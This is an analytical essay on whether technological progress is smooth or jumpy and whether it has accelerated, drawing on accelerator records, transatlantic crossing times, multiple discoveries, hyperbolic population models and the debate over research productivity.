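Individual technologies can advance in jumps while technology as a whole advances smoothly, and a smooth trend can also produce a jump. So people who call progress bursty and people who call it gradual may both be describing the same history correctly.

### Averaging over many fields

Imagine 400 fields of research that don't influence one another. Each year, each field has a 5% chance of doubling its performance, and otherwise it stands still. Researchers in any one field would experience plateaus and bursts, with an average wait of 20 years for a doubling. In any 40-year period, about 51 of the 400 fields would make no progress.

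The average of all the fields behaves very differently, because about 20 of them double every year. If we average the logarithms of performance, each doubling adds the same amount, ln 2 or about 0.693, wherever it happens. The average yearly gain is then

0.05 × 0.693 ≈ 0.035, or about 3.5%

The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year strays from this average, is

0.693 × √(0.05 × 0.95) / √400 ≈ 0.008, or about 0.8 percentage points

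So growth stays between 2% and 5% in about 19 years out of 20, and the ten-year average is nearly always between 3% and 4%. A graph of the average would look like steady exponential growth, even though no single field grew that way.

The curve is rougher if we add up the fields' performance instead of averaging the logarithms, because the luckiest fields come to dominate the total. After a century, the top 11 of the 400 fields would typically account for around 40% of the total.

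Averaging also works less well when the jumps differ greatly in size. Suppose jumps are ten times rarer, but each multiplies performance by about a thousand (ten doublings). Average growth is still 3.5% a year, but the standard deviation triples to about 2.4 percentage points, and no field improves in about one year out of seven. If a few jumps outweigh most of the others combined, adding more fields does little to smooth the curve.

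A bigger problem is that jumps can trigger one another. If the yearly gains of every two fields have a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation rises from 0.8 points to 4.8, which is more than the average growth. Even a million extra fields would barely reduce it. Real fields affect one another, as when cheap DNA sequencing supplied data for predicting protein structures. But that effect took about a decade, and such delays spread the jumps out.

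Finally, if every useful result depends on one field, the overall curve stays flat until that field advances, however fast the other 399 improve. Drug development has been a bit like this, since faster chemistry did little to shorten trials in patients.

It is unclear whether averaging explains much of the smoothness in real data. Grace expected narrow trends to be jumpier than broad ones, with the top speed of Volkswagens, for example, rising less evenly than the top speed of cars in general, but she hadn't tested this. She also thought it would make sense for measures that depend on many parts to be smoother, yet the eight basic physics trends she looked at were not especially jumpy.

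### One design after another

A curve can also stay smooth because a new design takes over when an old one reaches its limits. The standard example is the particle accelerator, which physicists use to smash particles together. In the 1950s the physicist Stanley Livingston plotted on a logarithmic scale the highest energies that accelerators had reached. The curve for each type of machine flattened, but newer types kept overtaking older ones, so the records lay close to a straight line.

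| Design | Example | Beam energy (million electronvolts) | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclotron | Berkeley, 1939 | 16 | Fast particles gain mass and fall out of step with the machine |
| Synchrocyclotron | Berkeley, 1946 | 190 | One solid magnet has to cover the particles' whole path |
| Synchrotron | Berkeley, 1954 | 6,200 | The beam spreads out, so the ring of magnets must be wide and heavy |
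| Strong-focusing synchrotron | Geneva, 1959 | 28,000 | A beam that hits a stationary target wastes most of its energy |

Over these twenty years, beam energy grew about 1,750-fold, or tenfold roughly every six years. Physicists then built colliders, in which two beams meet head-on. With a stationary target, the energy available for making new particles grows only as the square root of the beam's energy. The Large Hadron Collider's beams carry 6.8 trillion electronvolts each. A single beam hitting a stationary target would need about 100,000 trillion electronvolts to make the same energy available.

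Livingston plots usually give this much larger equivalent figure, so the choice of measure might have produced the smooth line. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2020) tested three alternatives: particle energy, the energy available in a collision, and a quantity that reflects how close the particles come to the speed of light. It fitted a single exponential trend to each and found no jump of more than ten years in any of them.

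A new design can overtake an old one without causing a jump in the record. If every design improves smoothly, the record at any time is the highest of several smooth curves. It can bend upwards where two curves cross, but it can't leap, because a new design doesn't affect the record until it overtakes the old one, when it is only just above the old one's level.

But the record still goes flat if the next design arrives late. Accelerator physicists had plenty of warning, because Hans Bethe and Morris Rose calculated in 1937 that cyclotrons would soon reach a limit. The land speed record, by contrast, went unbroken for 12 years from 1909, for 24 years from 1939 and for 27 years from 1970, according to AI Impacts. Accelerators may now be on a plateau too. The Large Hadron Collider's collision energy has only about doubled since 2010, and a machine that clearly beats it is probably decades away.

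### How smooth progress can cause a jump

A new technology can enter the record with a leap if something keeps it out until it is already far better than the old one. Short range did this to aircraft on the Atlantic. Liners took eight or nine days to cross in the 1860s, and the *Mauretania* took four and a half in 1907, according to *Liner Transatlantic Crossing Times, 1833–1952*. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only slightly ahead of the trend for ships. But it flew only a few hundred feet, and the crossing was at least 1,600 miles.

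Over the next sixteen years, aircraft improved in speed and range. By 1913 racing aircraft had passed 120 miles per hour, but they couldn't yet cross the Atlantic. In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours, averaging about 122 miles per hour, four times the speed of the fastest liner. This was a jump of 351 years of progress compared with ships, but it was unremarkable compared with earlier aircraft, since a rise from 30 to 122 miles per hour over sixteen years is about 9% a year.

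Missing data can't explain this jump. Shipping companies competed for the speed record, and AI Impacts considers the list of record crossings fairly complete. The war may have made the jump somewhat larger, because a newspaper that had offered a prize for the first flight suspended it during the fighting.

Intercontinental missiles repeated the pattern in 1957, and for them basic physics required a jump. A ballistic missile flies without power for most of its journey, like a thrown stone, so it has to start fast enough to reach its target. If we ignore air resistance and the earth's curvature, the greatest distance R that it can cover depends on its launch speed v and the strength of gravity g:

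R = v²/g

To travel 1,600 miles, a missile needs a launch speed of about 5 kilometres a second. At the best launch angle, 45 degrees, it moves forward at about 3.5 kilometres a second, or roughly 6,900 knots. The fastest earlier crossing in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* was by an airliner in 1945, at 288 knots. A missile slow enough to represent less than a century of progress at the earlier rate would have fallen into the sea within 300 kilometres.

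Grace points out that people could have predicted this jump by watching rockets instead of the record for crossing the Atlantic. In 1944 the German V-2 rocket flew several times faster than any aircraft, but its range was only about 200 miles. Anyone who expected the range of rockets to keep growing could have worked out how large the jump would be, though not the exact year.

Four of the ten largest jumps in AI Impacts' survey involved crossing the Atlantic. The two telegraph cables fit the same pattern as aircraft and missiles, because telegraphs had worked on land for years before a cable crossed the ocean. So some of the survey's largest jumps are evidence of steady progress in a technology that nobody was yet comparing with the record holder. Pass-or-fail tests of AI systems can similarly turn gradual improvement into a jump.

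Foresight of this kind has limits. An observer has to pick the right trend to watch, and in July 1919 that might have seemed to be airships, since one crossed the Atlantic three weeks after Alcock and Brown's plane. Some jumps have no earlier trend behind them. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, less than seven years before the first atomic bomb, so in 1937 there was no progress in fission to project forward.

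### When several people make the same discovery

Losing one inventor would not necessarily have interrupted the smooth accelerator record, because others came up with some of the same ideas. Vladimir Veksler in the Soviet Union and Edwin McMillan in the United States independently found the principle behind the synchrotron in 1944 and 1945. Nicholas Christofilos, an engineer in Athens, had the idea of strong focusing about two years before a group in New York announced it in 1952.

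The sociologist Robert Merton called such cases multiples. They matter for the shape of progress because rivals limit how long one person's bad luck can delay an advance. Suppose ten people are working on a problem and each has a 5% chance of solving it in any year. On average, someone succeeds after 2.5 years. If that person had died just before succeeding, the other nine would have needed another 2.7 years on average, while a single remaining rival would have needed 20.

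In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 multiples, which are discoveries or inventions made independently by more than one person. They concluded that inventions become inevitable once the preconditions exist and do not depend on any single inventor, according to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*. Merton proposed that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", so it is the discoveries made only once that need explaining, as *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts. He still thought that geniuses sped science up, because one genius does the work of many lesser scientists, who would eventually have made the same discoveries between them.

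In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) also admitted that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody has identified well. Historians seldom know how many people tried to solve a problem and failed. He warned that funders who support only one team to avoid duplication might make a discovery much less certain. In the example above, reducing ten researchers to one would raise the average wait from 2.5 years to 20.

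The main objection to lists of multiples is that they often group different discoveries together. Ogburn and Thomas named five claimants to the steamboat, in a passage quoted by Kelly (2010). Claude de Jouffroy's boat steamed up a French river for about 15 minutes in 1783, James Rumsey's used a jet of water to move, and Robert Fulton's began a profitable passenger service in 1807. They all made the invention if it is any boat with a steam engine, but if it is one that can run at a profit, the date depended much more on Fulton. The light bulb had 23 inventors before Thomas Edison, according to a history cited in *Progression of the Inevitable*, but most of their bulbs were impractical.

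Kuhn raised a similar problem in 1959, when he studied twelve people credited with discovering the conservation of energy between about 1830 and 1850. He found that they had rarely said the same thing, and that they looked like joint discoverers mainly because later physicists could see how their results fitted together. This weakens the claim that if one person had missed a discovery, another would have made the same one. It does less to weaken the claim that the general advance would have happened anyway, since a theory is likely to be found when twelve people have each found part of it.

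Lists of successes can't show how common multiples are, either. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that count them more systematically. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics, and 1.2% said that someone had beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, about 2.5% of projects get scooped. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found a similar rate, 2.9%, for protein structures. If someone else has a 2–3% chance of publishing an idea in any year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody else will publish it within twenty years.

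Important discoveries seem to have many more rivals. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, examined about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. For 105 of them he found some plausibly independent parallel effort, and for 72 he found more than one success or near-success. The larger count uses a generous definition. It includes the transistor, for example, because Julius Lilienfeld patented a similar idea in 1926, although he almost certainly couldn't have built a working one. The 72 are better evidence, and they still make up 38% of the list.

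Clancy calculates that if a rival has a 10% chance of publishing each year, the chance of a twenty-year gap is 12%. He suspects that long gaps are most likely for ideas whose importance becomes clear only after they are discovered, because few people work on them before then. The first ceramic superconductor may have been one such idea, since hardly anyone else was looking for superconductors among ceramics.

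The Cold War roughly tested what happens when two groups of scientists work separately. Soviet and American mathematicians had limited contact for decades, and each group developed subjects that the other neglected. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for twenty years when he asked a Soviet colleague and learned that mathematicians there had done a lot of work on such questions. Yet when the Soviet Union collapsed and its work became easier to read, the total output of mathematics papers didn't change much. Clancy concludes that the main body of knowledge is robust, but the particular specialties that grow out of it could have been different.

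Even advances that don't depend on any one person can come in bursts, because a new tool may put many discoveries within reach at the same time. Once people began to understand electricity, many thought of using it to send signals, drive machines and make light. If any one of these inventors had been missing, the dates might have changed by only a few years, and the inventions would still have come in a burst.

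## Whether progress has accelerated over the centuries

People who think progress has been speeding up for centuries usually cite the growth of the scientific literature, lists of great events that seem to come closer and closer together, or the growth of the world's population and economy. The literature and the lists are weaker evidence than they seem. The percentage growth rates of population and output did rise over the long run, but it's unclear whether they rose gradually, and they stopped rising about half a century ago.

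### Counting journals and papers

Price counted scientific journals and found that their number had doubled every 10 to 15 years since the early eighteenth century, according to Pendlebury's *Science's Go-Go Growth*. Price knew this growth couldn't continue. In *The Big Crunch*, Goodstein (1994) extended Price's trend and got a million journals by 2000, but the actual number was nearer 40,000.

Price also estimated that 80 to 90 percent of all the scientists who had ever lived were still alive, in a passage that Today in Science History quotes. Steady growth can produce such a figure without a sudden explosion in numbers. If the number of people who have ever been scientists doubles every 15 years, 45 years ago it was an eighth of what it is now. The other seven-eighths, or 87.5 percent, became scientists within the past 45 years, and most of them will still be alive. With the same doubling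 time, the share still alive would have been similar in 1800.

Science is accelerating in percentage terms only if its doubling time is shrinking. Bornmann and Mutz (2014), in *Growth rates of modern science*, seemed to find this by sorting the references in modern papers by the year of the work cited. Their method exaggerates recent growth, because researchers mostly cite recent work and have forgotten most old papers. By this measure, science grew by less than 1% a year until the middle of the eighteenth century, by 2–3% until the period between the world wars, and by 8–9% after that.

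Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in a follow-up also titled *Growth rates of modern science*, counted the papers themselves in four large databases. The tripling disappeared:

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

The scientific literature grew by an average of 4.1% a year over its whole history. The growth rate did not rise steadily after 1815, and it was slightly higher in the age of steam than in the age of computers. Bornmann and colleagues associate the slower growth after 1881 with two economic depressions and two world wars.

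The 2.87% figure for the first period overstates growth in yearly output, because Bornmann and colleagues used the running total of all papers published up to each year. Even if scientists had published the same number of papers every year from 1665, the running total would have grown by about 2% a year between 1675 and 1809. To match the 2.87%, yearly output would have needed to grow by only about 1.4% a year. So growth may really have accelerated in the early nineteenth century, but this looks like a single rise in the growth rate.

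Newer figures continue the post-war trend. According to *Discovery* (2026), a report from NCSES, the US government's statistics agency for science, researchers published 2.19 million articles in 2014 and 3.53 million in 2024, growth of 4.9% a year. China and India supplied almost two-thirds of the increase, while American output barely changed.

### What the counts leave out

The number of papers published mostly reflects how many people are writing them. Bornmann and colleagues cite a study by Daniele Fanelli and Vincent Larivière of more than 40,000 scientists who began publishing between 1900 and 1998. Scientists put their names on more papers than they used to, but they also have more co-authors. After adjusting for co-authorship, Fanelli and Larivière found that the publication rate per scientist had not increased overall and had mostly declined.

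Publishing habits matter too, and they can change quickly. Contaldi (2026), in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, examined submissions to arXiv, a website where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers, usually before journals have reviewed them. Submissions grew by about 9% a year for three decades, but in the first nine months of 2026 they were 30% higher than in the same months of 2025. The trend broke between December 2025 and February 2026, soon after companies released AI models that could work on long tasks with little supervision. Excluding papers also listed under computer science, mathematicians posted 3,945 papers in September 2025 and 8,203 a year later.

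The surge was strongest where research consists mainly of reasoning and writing. Annual growth in submissions rose from 4.3% to 21.6% in theoretical particle physics but fell from 13.8% to 10.6% in experimental particle physics. Papers with a single author also became more common. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) found that they rose by 54.7% in mathematics over the first eight months of the year, compared with 33.6% for all mathematics papers. AI is the obvious explanation for the surge, though the timing doesn't prove it. (Contaldi had an AI model do the analysis and write the first draft, as an experiment.) Some of the extra papers may contain good mathematics, but arXiv's managers complained of thin and machine-written papers and limited everyone to two submissions a month from October 2026. The higher count doesn't mean that mathematics is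 now advancing twice as fast.

Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, tried to measure what papers add to knowledge. They used 213 million publications from 1800 to 2020 and treated each citation as a link through which one paper inherits ideas from another. Their index measures how much this network of links reduces the uncertainty, in the sense used in information theory, of an unorganised collection of papers. They found that the number of papers grew exponentially while the index grew almost linearly, with occasional changes of slope around major breakthroughs. (Tijssen and colleagues mistakenly describe the linear result as one about the number of papers.)

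If the index is a good measure of knowledge, the percentage growth rate of knowledge has been falling. But information theorists measure uncertainty in bits, a logarithmic unit. Picking one paper at random from a thousand involves about 10 bits of uncertainty, and from a million about 20. An exponentially growing literature could therefore produce a nearly straight line whatever the papers contained. Kang and colleagues concede that their index is new and not widely accepted. They also found no clear trend in the time from proposal to proof for 61 mathematical conjectures proved since 1960. This is some evidence for a steady pace, but the sample is small and covers only one field.

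### Kurzweil's milestones

The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that technology speeds up because each stage provides better tools for creating the next. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring as much progress as 20,000 years at the rate of its first years. In another Edge piece, he contrasted stone tools and fire, which took tens of thousands of years to catch on, with the printing press, which took about a century. Engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper, and computers now do much of the detailed design of their successors.

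The last example describes a real feedback, but Kurzweil has no unit of progress to give his numbers meaning. The numbers also aren't quite consistent. If the rate of progress doubled every decade, the twentieth century would have contained about 14 years of progress at its final rate, but he says 25. Doubling every decade is only exponential growth of about 7% a year. Kurzweil also claims that the exponential growth rate is itself rising, and this is the claim that needs historical evidence.

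Much of that support comes from a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line, with the gaps between events shrinking towards the present.

The physicist Theodore Modis, who had collected many of the lists that Kurzweil used, became one of the main critics of this argument. Compilers have to decide what counts as a milestone, and they often read the same books, so lists that agree are not independent evidence. Modis also thought that an S-shaped curve fitted the milestones well, which would mean that the gaps between them were about to lengthen. He did not expect the next milestone until the 2030s.

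Another problem is that we remember recent events in much finer detail. The personal computer and the internet usually count as separate milestones, while thousands of years of improvements to stone tools may count as one. In ten thousand years, historians might well treat everything from the steam engine to the internet as a single event.

Almost any list of events would also look like a straight line on this chart. An event from a million years ago can't be followed by a gap of more than a million years, and an event from ten years ago can't be followed by a gap of more than ten. So if a list covers billions of years and continues almost to the present, the gaps have to shrink. Suppose someone picks one event from a billion years ago, one from a hundred million, one from ten million, and so on down to ten years ago. Each gap between events is then 90% of the earlier event's age, and the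 points form a straight line. A scholar who did this in 1500 would have drawn the same line and concluded that history was about to reach its climax.

One way to reduce this bias is to rely on later judgments. The political scientist Charles Murray counted scientific achievements from before 1950 using only reference works written after 1950. According to *Scientific stagnation*, a collection of notes on this literature, he found that achievements per head of population peaked in the late nineteenth century. The total didn't necessarily peak then, since the population was growing, and reference books have their own biases. Still, his count doesn't show the pattern that Kurzweil's argument depends on.

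### More people, more ideas

The growth of population and output is better evidence, because it comes with a plausible mechanism and a quantity people can at least try to count. The economist Michael Kremer described the mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Each person has some chance of thinking of something useful, and everyone else can then use the idea without having to invent it again. If the chance per person stays the same, twice as many people will improve technology at twice the percentage rate.

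For most of history, better technology also led to more people. When farmers learned to grow more food, more of their children survived, until the extra mouths had brought income per person back to roughly where it started. Population therefore grew in step with technology. If P is the population and c is a constant, these two assumptions give

growth rate of P = c × P

So a population of 200 million should grow twice as fast, in percentage terms, as one of 100 million. The curve that satisfies this equation is a hyperbola:

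P = 1 / (c × years left)

Here "years left" means the time until the date when the formula gives an infinite population. P doubles each time the years left halve, so each doubling takes half the time that remains.

Kremer compared this prediction with estimates of the world's population going back a million years. He found that, until recent decades, the population had generally grown faster when it was larger. He also compared populations that were cut off from one another about 12,000 years ago, when the ice sheets melted and the seas rose. Around 1500, as Europeans were bringing them back into contact, Eurasia and Africa together had the most people and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then mainland Australia, then Tasmania. The inhabitants of Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania, had died out.

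The theory predicts that ranking, but the test covers only five regions, and they differed in more than size. Eurasia, for example, had far more wild plants and animals that people could domesticate than Australia did. The test therefore supports the claim that more people produce more ideas, but does not show how strong the effect is.

### A forecast for 13 November 2026

The most famous hyperbola appeared thirty years before Kremer's paper. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of the world's population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted this formula:

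population = 179 billion / (years left)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that each doubling takes almost exactly half the time left. In the best fit, population becomes infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, give or take 5.5 years. Von Foerster and colleagues supposed that animals in a crowd mostly compete, whereas people can talk to one another and cooperate against nature, so larger human populations might grow faster. They didn't base the formula on inventions in particular.

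Von Foerster and his colleagues were partly joking. They calculated that Napoleon could have predicted the date of infinite population to within 30 years and Charlemagne to within 300. Run backwards, their formula put the first human 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe. According to Time, von Foerster did not really believe that the population would become infinite. The group's serious proposal was to limit families to slightly more than two children.

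The formula did well for decades:

| Year | Population from the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |

Stuart Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", was right about the number of people, but growth had already slowed. The world's population grew fastest in the 1960s, at a little over 2% a year. By 1980 the formula required 2.1%, but the actual rate had dropped to about 1.8%. The population stayed above the curve until the mid-1990s only because it had built up a lead. *End of the world in 2026?*, which replots the curve with newer data, dates the departure from the doomsday curve to around 2000, though the slowdown was visible in the growth rate some twenty years earlier.

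A good fit over nearly two thousand years therefore gave almost no warning that the pattern was about to break. It helps to know why a curve should continue, but von Foerster's explanation, that people cooperate better in larger numbers, gave no reason for them to start having fewer children.

### A smooth curve or a few steps

David Roodman, an economist, revived the hyperbolic model of economic growth in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He fitted it to estimates of world economic output over the past 12,000 years and added random shocks, so that plagues or lucky inventions could push growth away from its trend for a long time. His central estimate of when output would become infinite was 2047. He didn't expect this to happen, and took the result as a sign that the economy is less stable than a century or two of steady growth suggests. Output grew faster during the Industrial Revolution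 than his model predicted from earlier data, and more slowly in recent decades.

Another economist, Robin Hanson, had already described history differently in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), as a few long periods of exponential growth with short transitions between them. The world economy doubled roughly every 225,000 years when people hunted and gathered, every 900 years when they farmed, and every 15 years or less once they had industry. Growth in each new period was roughly a hundred times faster than in the last. Another transition of that size might make the economy double in days or weeks. Hanson called this only a weak suggestion, which seems right, since it extrapolates from two transitions.

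If growth follows a hyperbola, it should keep accelerating, and a few slow decades are a deviation from the trend. In Hanson's account, the growth rate stays the same until something as important as farming or industry comes along, and the dates of the last two transitions are little help in predicting the next.

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the evidence can't support the hyperbola over a few separate jumps in the growth rate. There was no world census in 5000 BC, so historians have estimated early populations from scraps of evidence, and economists then estimated output mostly from those populations. The data clearly show that growth was faster after the spread of farming than before, and much faster after about 1800, but both a hyperbola and a series of jumps fit that pattern.

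How much depends on single guesses is easy to check. Kremer's figures include 4 million people in 10,000 BC and 610 million in 1700. For AD 1 he used 170 million, but other respectable estimates are around 300 million:

| Assumed population in AD 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Growth per year, AD 1 to 1700 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 0.037% | 0.075% |
| 300 million | 0.043% | 0.042% |

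Growth doubled with the lower estimate, but with the higher one it didn't change in almost twelve thousand years, even though the population had become many times larger. Von Foerster's formula gives about 95 million for AD 1, well below either estimate.

Even Kremer's figures don't show growth rising smoothly. They imply that the population grew by about 0.12% a year in the last thousand years BC but by only about 0.04% a year in the next thousand, when there were far more people to have ideas. Roodman's model can accommodate a slowdown like this because it includes random shocks. But a model that allows for a thousand-year setback is hard to refute, and I expect a staircase with similar shocks would do about as well. Garfinkel's objection therefore makes the long record poor evidence for smooth acceleration between the great transitions. It doesn't refute Kremer's mechanism, since more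 people probably did produce more ideas.

### Why the acceleration stopped

Kremer's loop depends on people having more children when output rises. Starting in Europe in the nineteenth century, families had fewer children as they became richer and child mortality fell. Women worldwide had about five children on average in the early 1960s, and they now have a little over two. Kremer had allowed for this by assuming that population growth rises with income when people are poor and falls with income when they are rich.

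When population growth slowed, governments and companies employed a rising share of people in research, which kept the supply of ideas from collapsing. This can offset slower population growth for decades, but the share can't rise forever, and many economists think each researcher now achieves less. World output per person has kept growing, but its percentage growth rate hasn't kept rising as it would under hyperbolic growth.

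Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes this as the cancellation of a singularity and asks whether AI could bring it back. People could use extra output to build machines that do research, much as farming families once used extra food to raise more children. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones found in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that growth could accelerate without limit if machines took over all the tasks involved in producing ideas, but that a few essential tasks that are hard to speed up could hold growth back. Factories can also make computers much faster than families can raise researchers, so a restored loop between output and research might run far faster than the old one.

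## Whether research now yields less per researcher

Economic growth in the United States has held steady or slowed for decades, while spending on research has multiplied. The obvious explanation is that each researcher now achieves less. Bloom, Jones and colleagues argued in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that this is true in almost every area they studied, from computer chips to heart disease. Their paper persuaded many economists, but critics dispute the unit it uses to measure progress, its count of researchers and its conclusion that ideas have become scarce. Others have tried to measure the decline by asking scientists to rate discoveries or by tracing citations, and those results are disputed too.

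### Eighteen times the researchers for the same doubling

Bloom and his colleagues define research productivity as a percentage growth rate divided by the number of effective researchers. In other words:

growth rate = research productivity × effective researchers

They measure research input by dividing spending on research by the average earnings of men with a university degree, rather than by counting researchers. This gives the number of such men the money could have hired. Spending on machines therefore counts as research input, and a less talented researcher on a lower salary counts as less than one person.

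The theory they wanted to test comes from the economist Paul Romer. In his 1990 model, a constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth, and twice as many researchers produce twice the growth rate. Computer chips make a clean test because their growth rate has hardly changed. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, or 35% a year if the growth compounds continuously. In a 2017 draft of the paper, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers:

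| | 1971 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in transistors per chip | 35% | 35% |
| Effective researchers (1971 = 1) | 1 | 18 |
| Growth per unit of research | 35% | 1.9% |

Research productivity fell 18-fold, halving about every ten years. If Romer's model had held for chips, the number of transistors on a chip would have been doubling every six weeks by 2014.

Research productivity in chips fell so far mainly because companies expanded their research so much. Each 1% improvement in chips made the next 1% only about 0.2% harder to achieve. The equivalent figure for the US economy as a whole is above 3%. (The inverse of this figure is the returns ratio, which matters for forecasts of an intelligence explosion.) By this measure, chips were unusually easy to keep improving, and demand for them was strong enough that companies could pay for the extra researchers.

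### Crops, medicine and the whole economy

American farmers' yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat have grown by about 1.5% a year on average since 1960. Bloom and colleagues compared this growth with spending on better seeds, and then with a broader total that includes crop protection, such as pesticides:

| Crop, 1969–2009 | Rise in seed research | Fall in its productivity | Rise in broader research | Fall in its productivity |
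|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 23-fold | 52-fold | 5.3-fold | 12-fold |
| Soybeans | 23-fold | 19-fold | 7.3-fold | 5.8-fold |
| Cotton | 11-fold | 3.8-fold | 1.7-fold | none (1.7-fold rise) |
| Wheat | 6.1-fold | 12-fold | 2.0-fold | 3.8-fold |

Seven of the eight comparisons show a decline, but its size depends heavily on what counts as relevant research. For corn, the broader definition cuts the decline by more than three-quarters.

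The medical figures are less reliable. Bloom and colleagues couldn't get research spending for each disease, so they used the number of scientific publications as the input and years of life saved as the output. Publications are a poor measure of effort, because researchers who split the same work into more papers will look less productive. For all cancers together, research productivity fell 1.2-fold between 1975 and 2006 if they counted every publication, but 4.8-fold if they counted only clinical trials. For heart disease between 1968 and 2011, the falls were 5.3-fold and 25-fold. Cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s and less productive after that. The long-run fall in new drugs per dollar of research spending is better documented.

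Research could get harder in all these fields while researchers kept opening new ones, much as Holton described in physics. So Bloom and colleagues also looked at the whole US economy. They measured research output by growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of economic growth that extra workers and machines don't explain. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, the effective number of researchers rose 23-fold and research productivity fell 41-fold. TFP growth fell by less than half, so most of the fall in research productivity comes from the rise in effort. At that rate, research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same pace.

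### Percentages or fixed amounts

These results depend on the assumption that a constant flow of ideas produces constant percentage growth. Bloom and colleagues call this a convenient definition and admit that a better title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

The choice of unit can reverse the result. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, point out that chip makers were adding over a million times as many transistors per year in 2014 as in 1971. If an idea is something that adds a fixed number of transistors, researchers became about 64,000 times more productive. That seems a bad unit for chips, though, because an extra thousand transistors transformed a chip in 1971 but nobody would notice them on a chip with billions.

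Measuring growth in fixed amounts is a more serious option for the economy. The economist Thomas Philippon argued in 2022 that total factor productivity (TFP) grows by a roughly constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage. If he is right, the percentage growth rate falls even when progress is steady, so the fall needs no special explanation. Guzey and colleagues likewise find that American TFP has risen in roughly a straight line since 1950.

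But research productivity still falls when growth is counted in fixed amounts. If the yearly gain stays the same while the number of researchers rises 23-fold, the gain per researcher falls 23-fold. The actual yearly gain seems to have risen a little. Bloom and colleagues put average TFP growth at about 1.5% a year, which would roughly triple its level over seventy years. Counted in fixed amounts, their 41-fold fall in research productivity therefore becomes about 14-fold. They argued similarly in their reply to Guzey's group that if even linear growth takes exponentially more research, exponential growth is certainly getting harder. The choice of unit matters much less for the economy than for chips, where it is decisive.

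Guzey and colleagues make a better objection, which is that Bloom's team chose units inconsistently. The team switched from percentages to years of life in the medical cases because life expectancy had risen in a straight line, but kept percentages for crop yields, which had also risen in a straight line. If economists pick whichever unit makes past progress look constant, measured output can't change much, and the result depends almost entirely on the number of researchers.

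Guzey's group also suggests that each extra year of life should take more ideas than the last, because the risk of death rises steeply with age. On that assumption, medical researchers became 1.2 times *more* productive between 1975 and 2006. This is a reasonable way to judge the researchers, but extra years of life still take more and more research to gain. Researchers can be as inventive as ever and achieve less, because the remaining problems are harder.

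There is a similar ambiguity about living standards. A fixed gain in income matters less to people who are already rich, which is one reason to prefer percentages. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* grants this but asks why it should surprise anyone, and why percentage growth should be the benchmark. Percentages are clearly the right measure of whether growth can continue at 2% a year, but much less clearly the right measure of whether scientists are finding less.

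### How many researchers work on chips?

The 18-fold rise in chip research is also uncertain, because semiconductor firms do research on many things besides packing more transistors onto a chip. In 1970, 75% of Intel's patents were for semiconductors, but by 2010 only 8% were. When Bloom and colleagues used patents to estimate how much of the research was relevant, their estimates of the rise ranged from 8-fold to 26-fold.

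Guzey and colleagues start from the lowest of these figures and show how a few further assumptions could make the rise disappear:

| Assumption | Rise in chip research |
|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues' main estimate | 18-fold |
| Leave out research that isn't on semiconductors | 8-fold |
| Half of the remaining growth went into other uses, such as solar cells and sensors | 4-fold |
| The best engineers moved to software, so the average researcher has a quarter as many ideas | none |
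| Firms grew old and bureaucratic, which halved what each researcher gets done | halved |

Only the first of these adjustments rests on data about the firms. Guzey's group presents the rest as a hypothetical exercise and says it is implausible that chip research didn't grow. The last assumption doesn't really help their case, since it means that bureaucracy did make research less productive.

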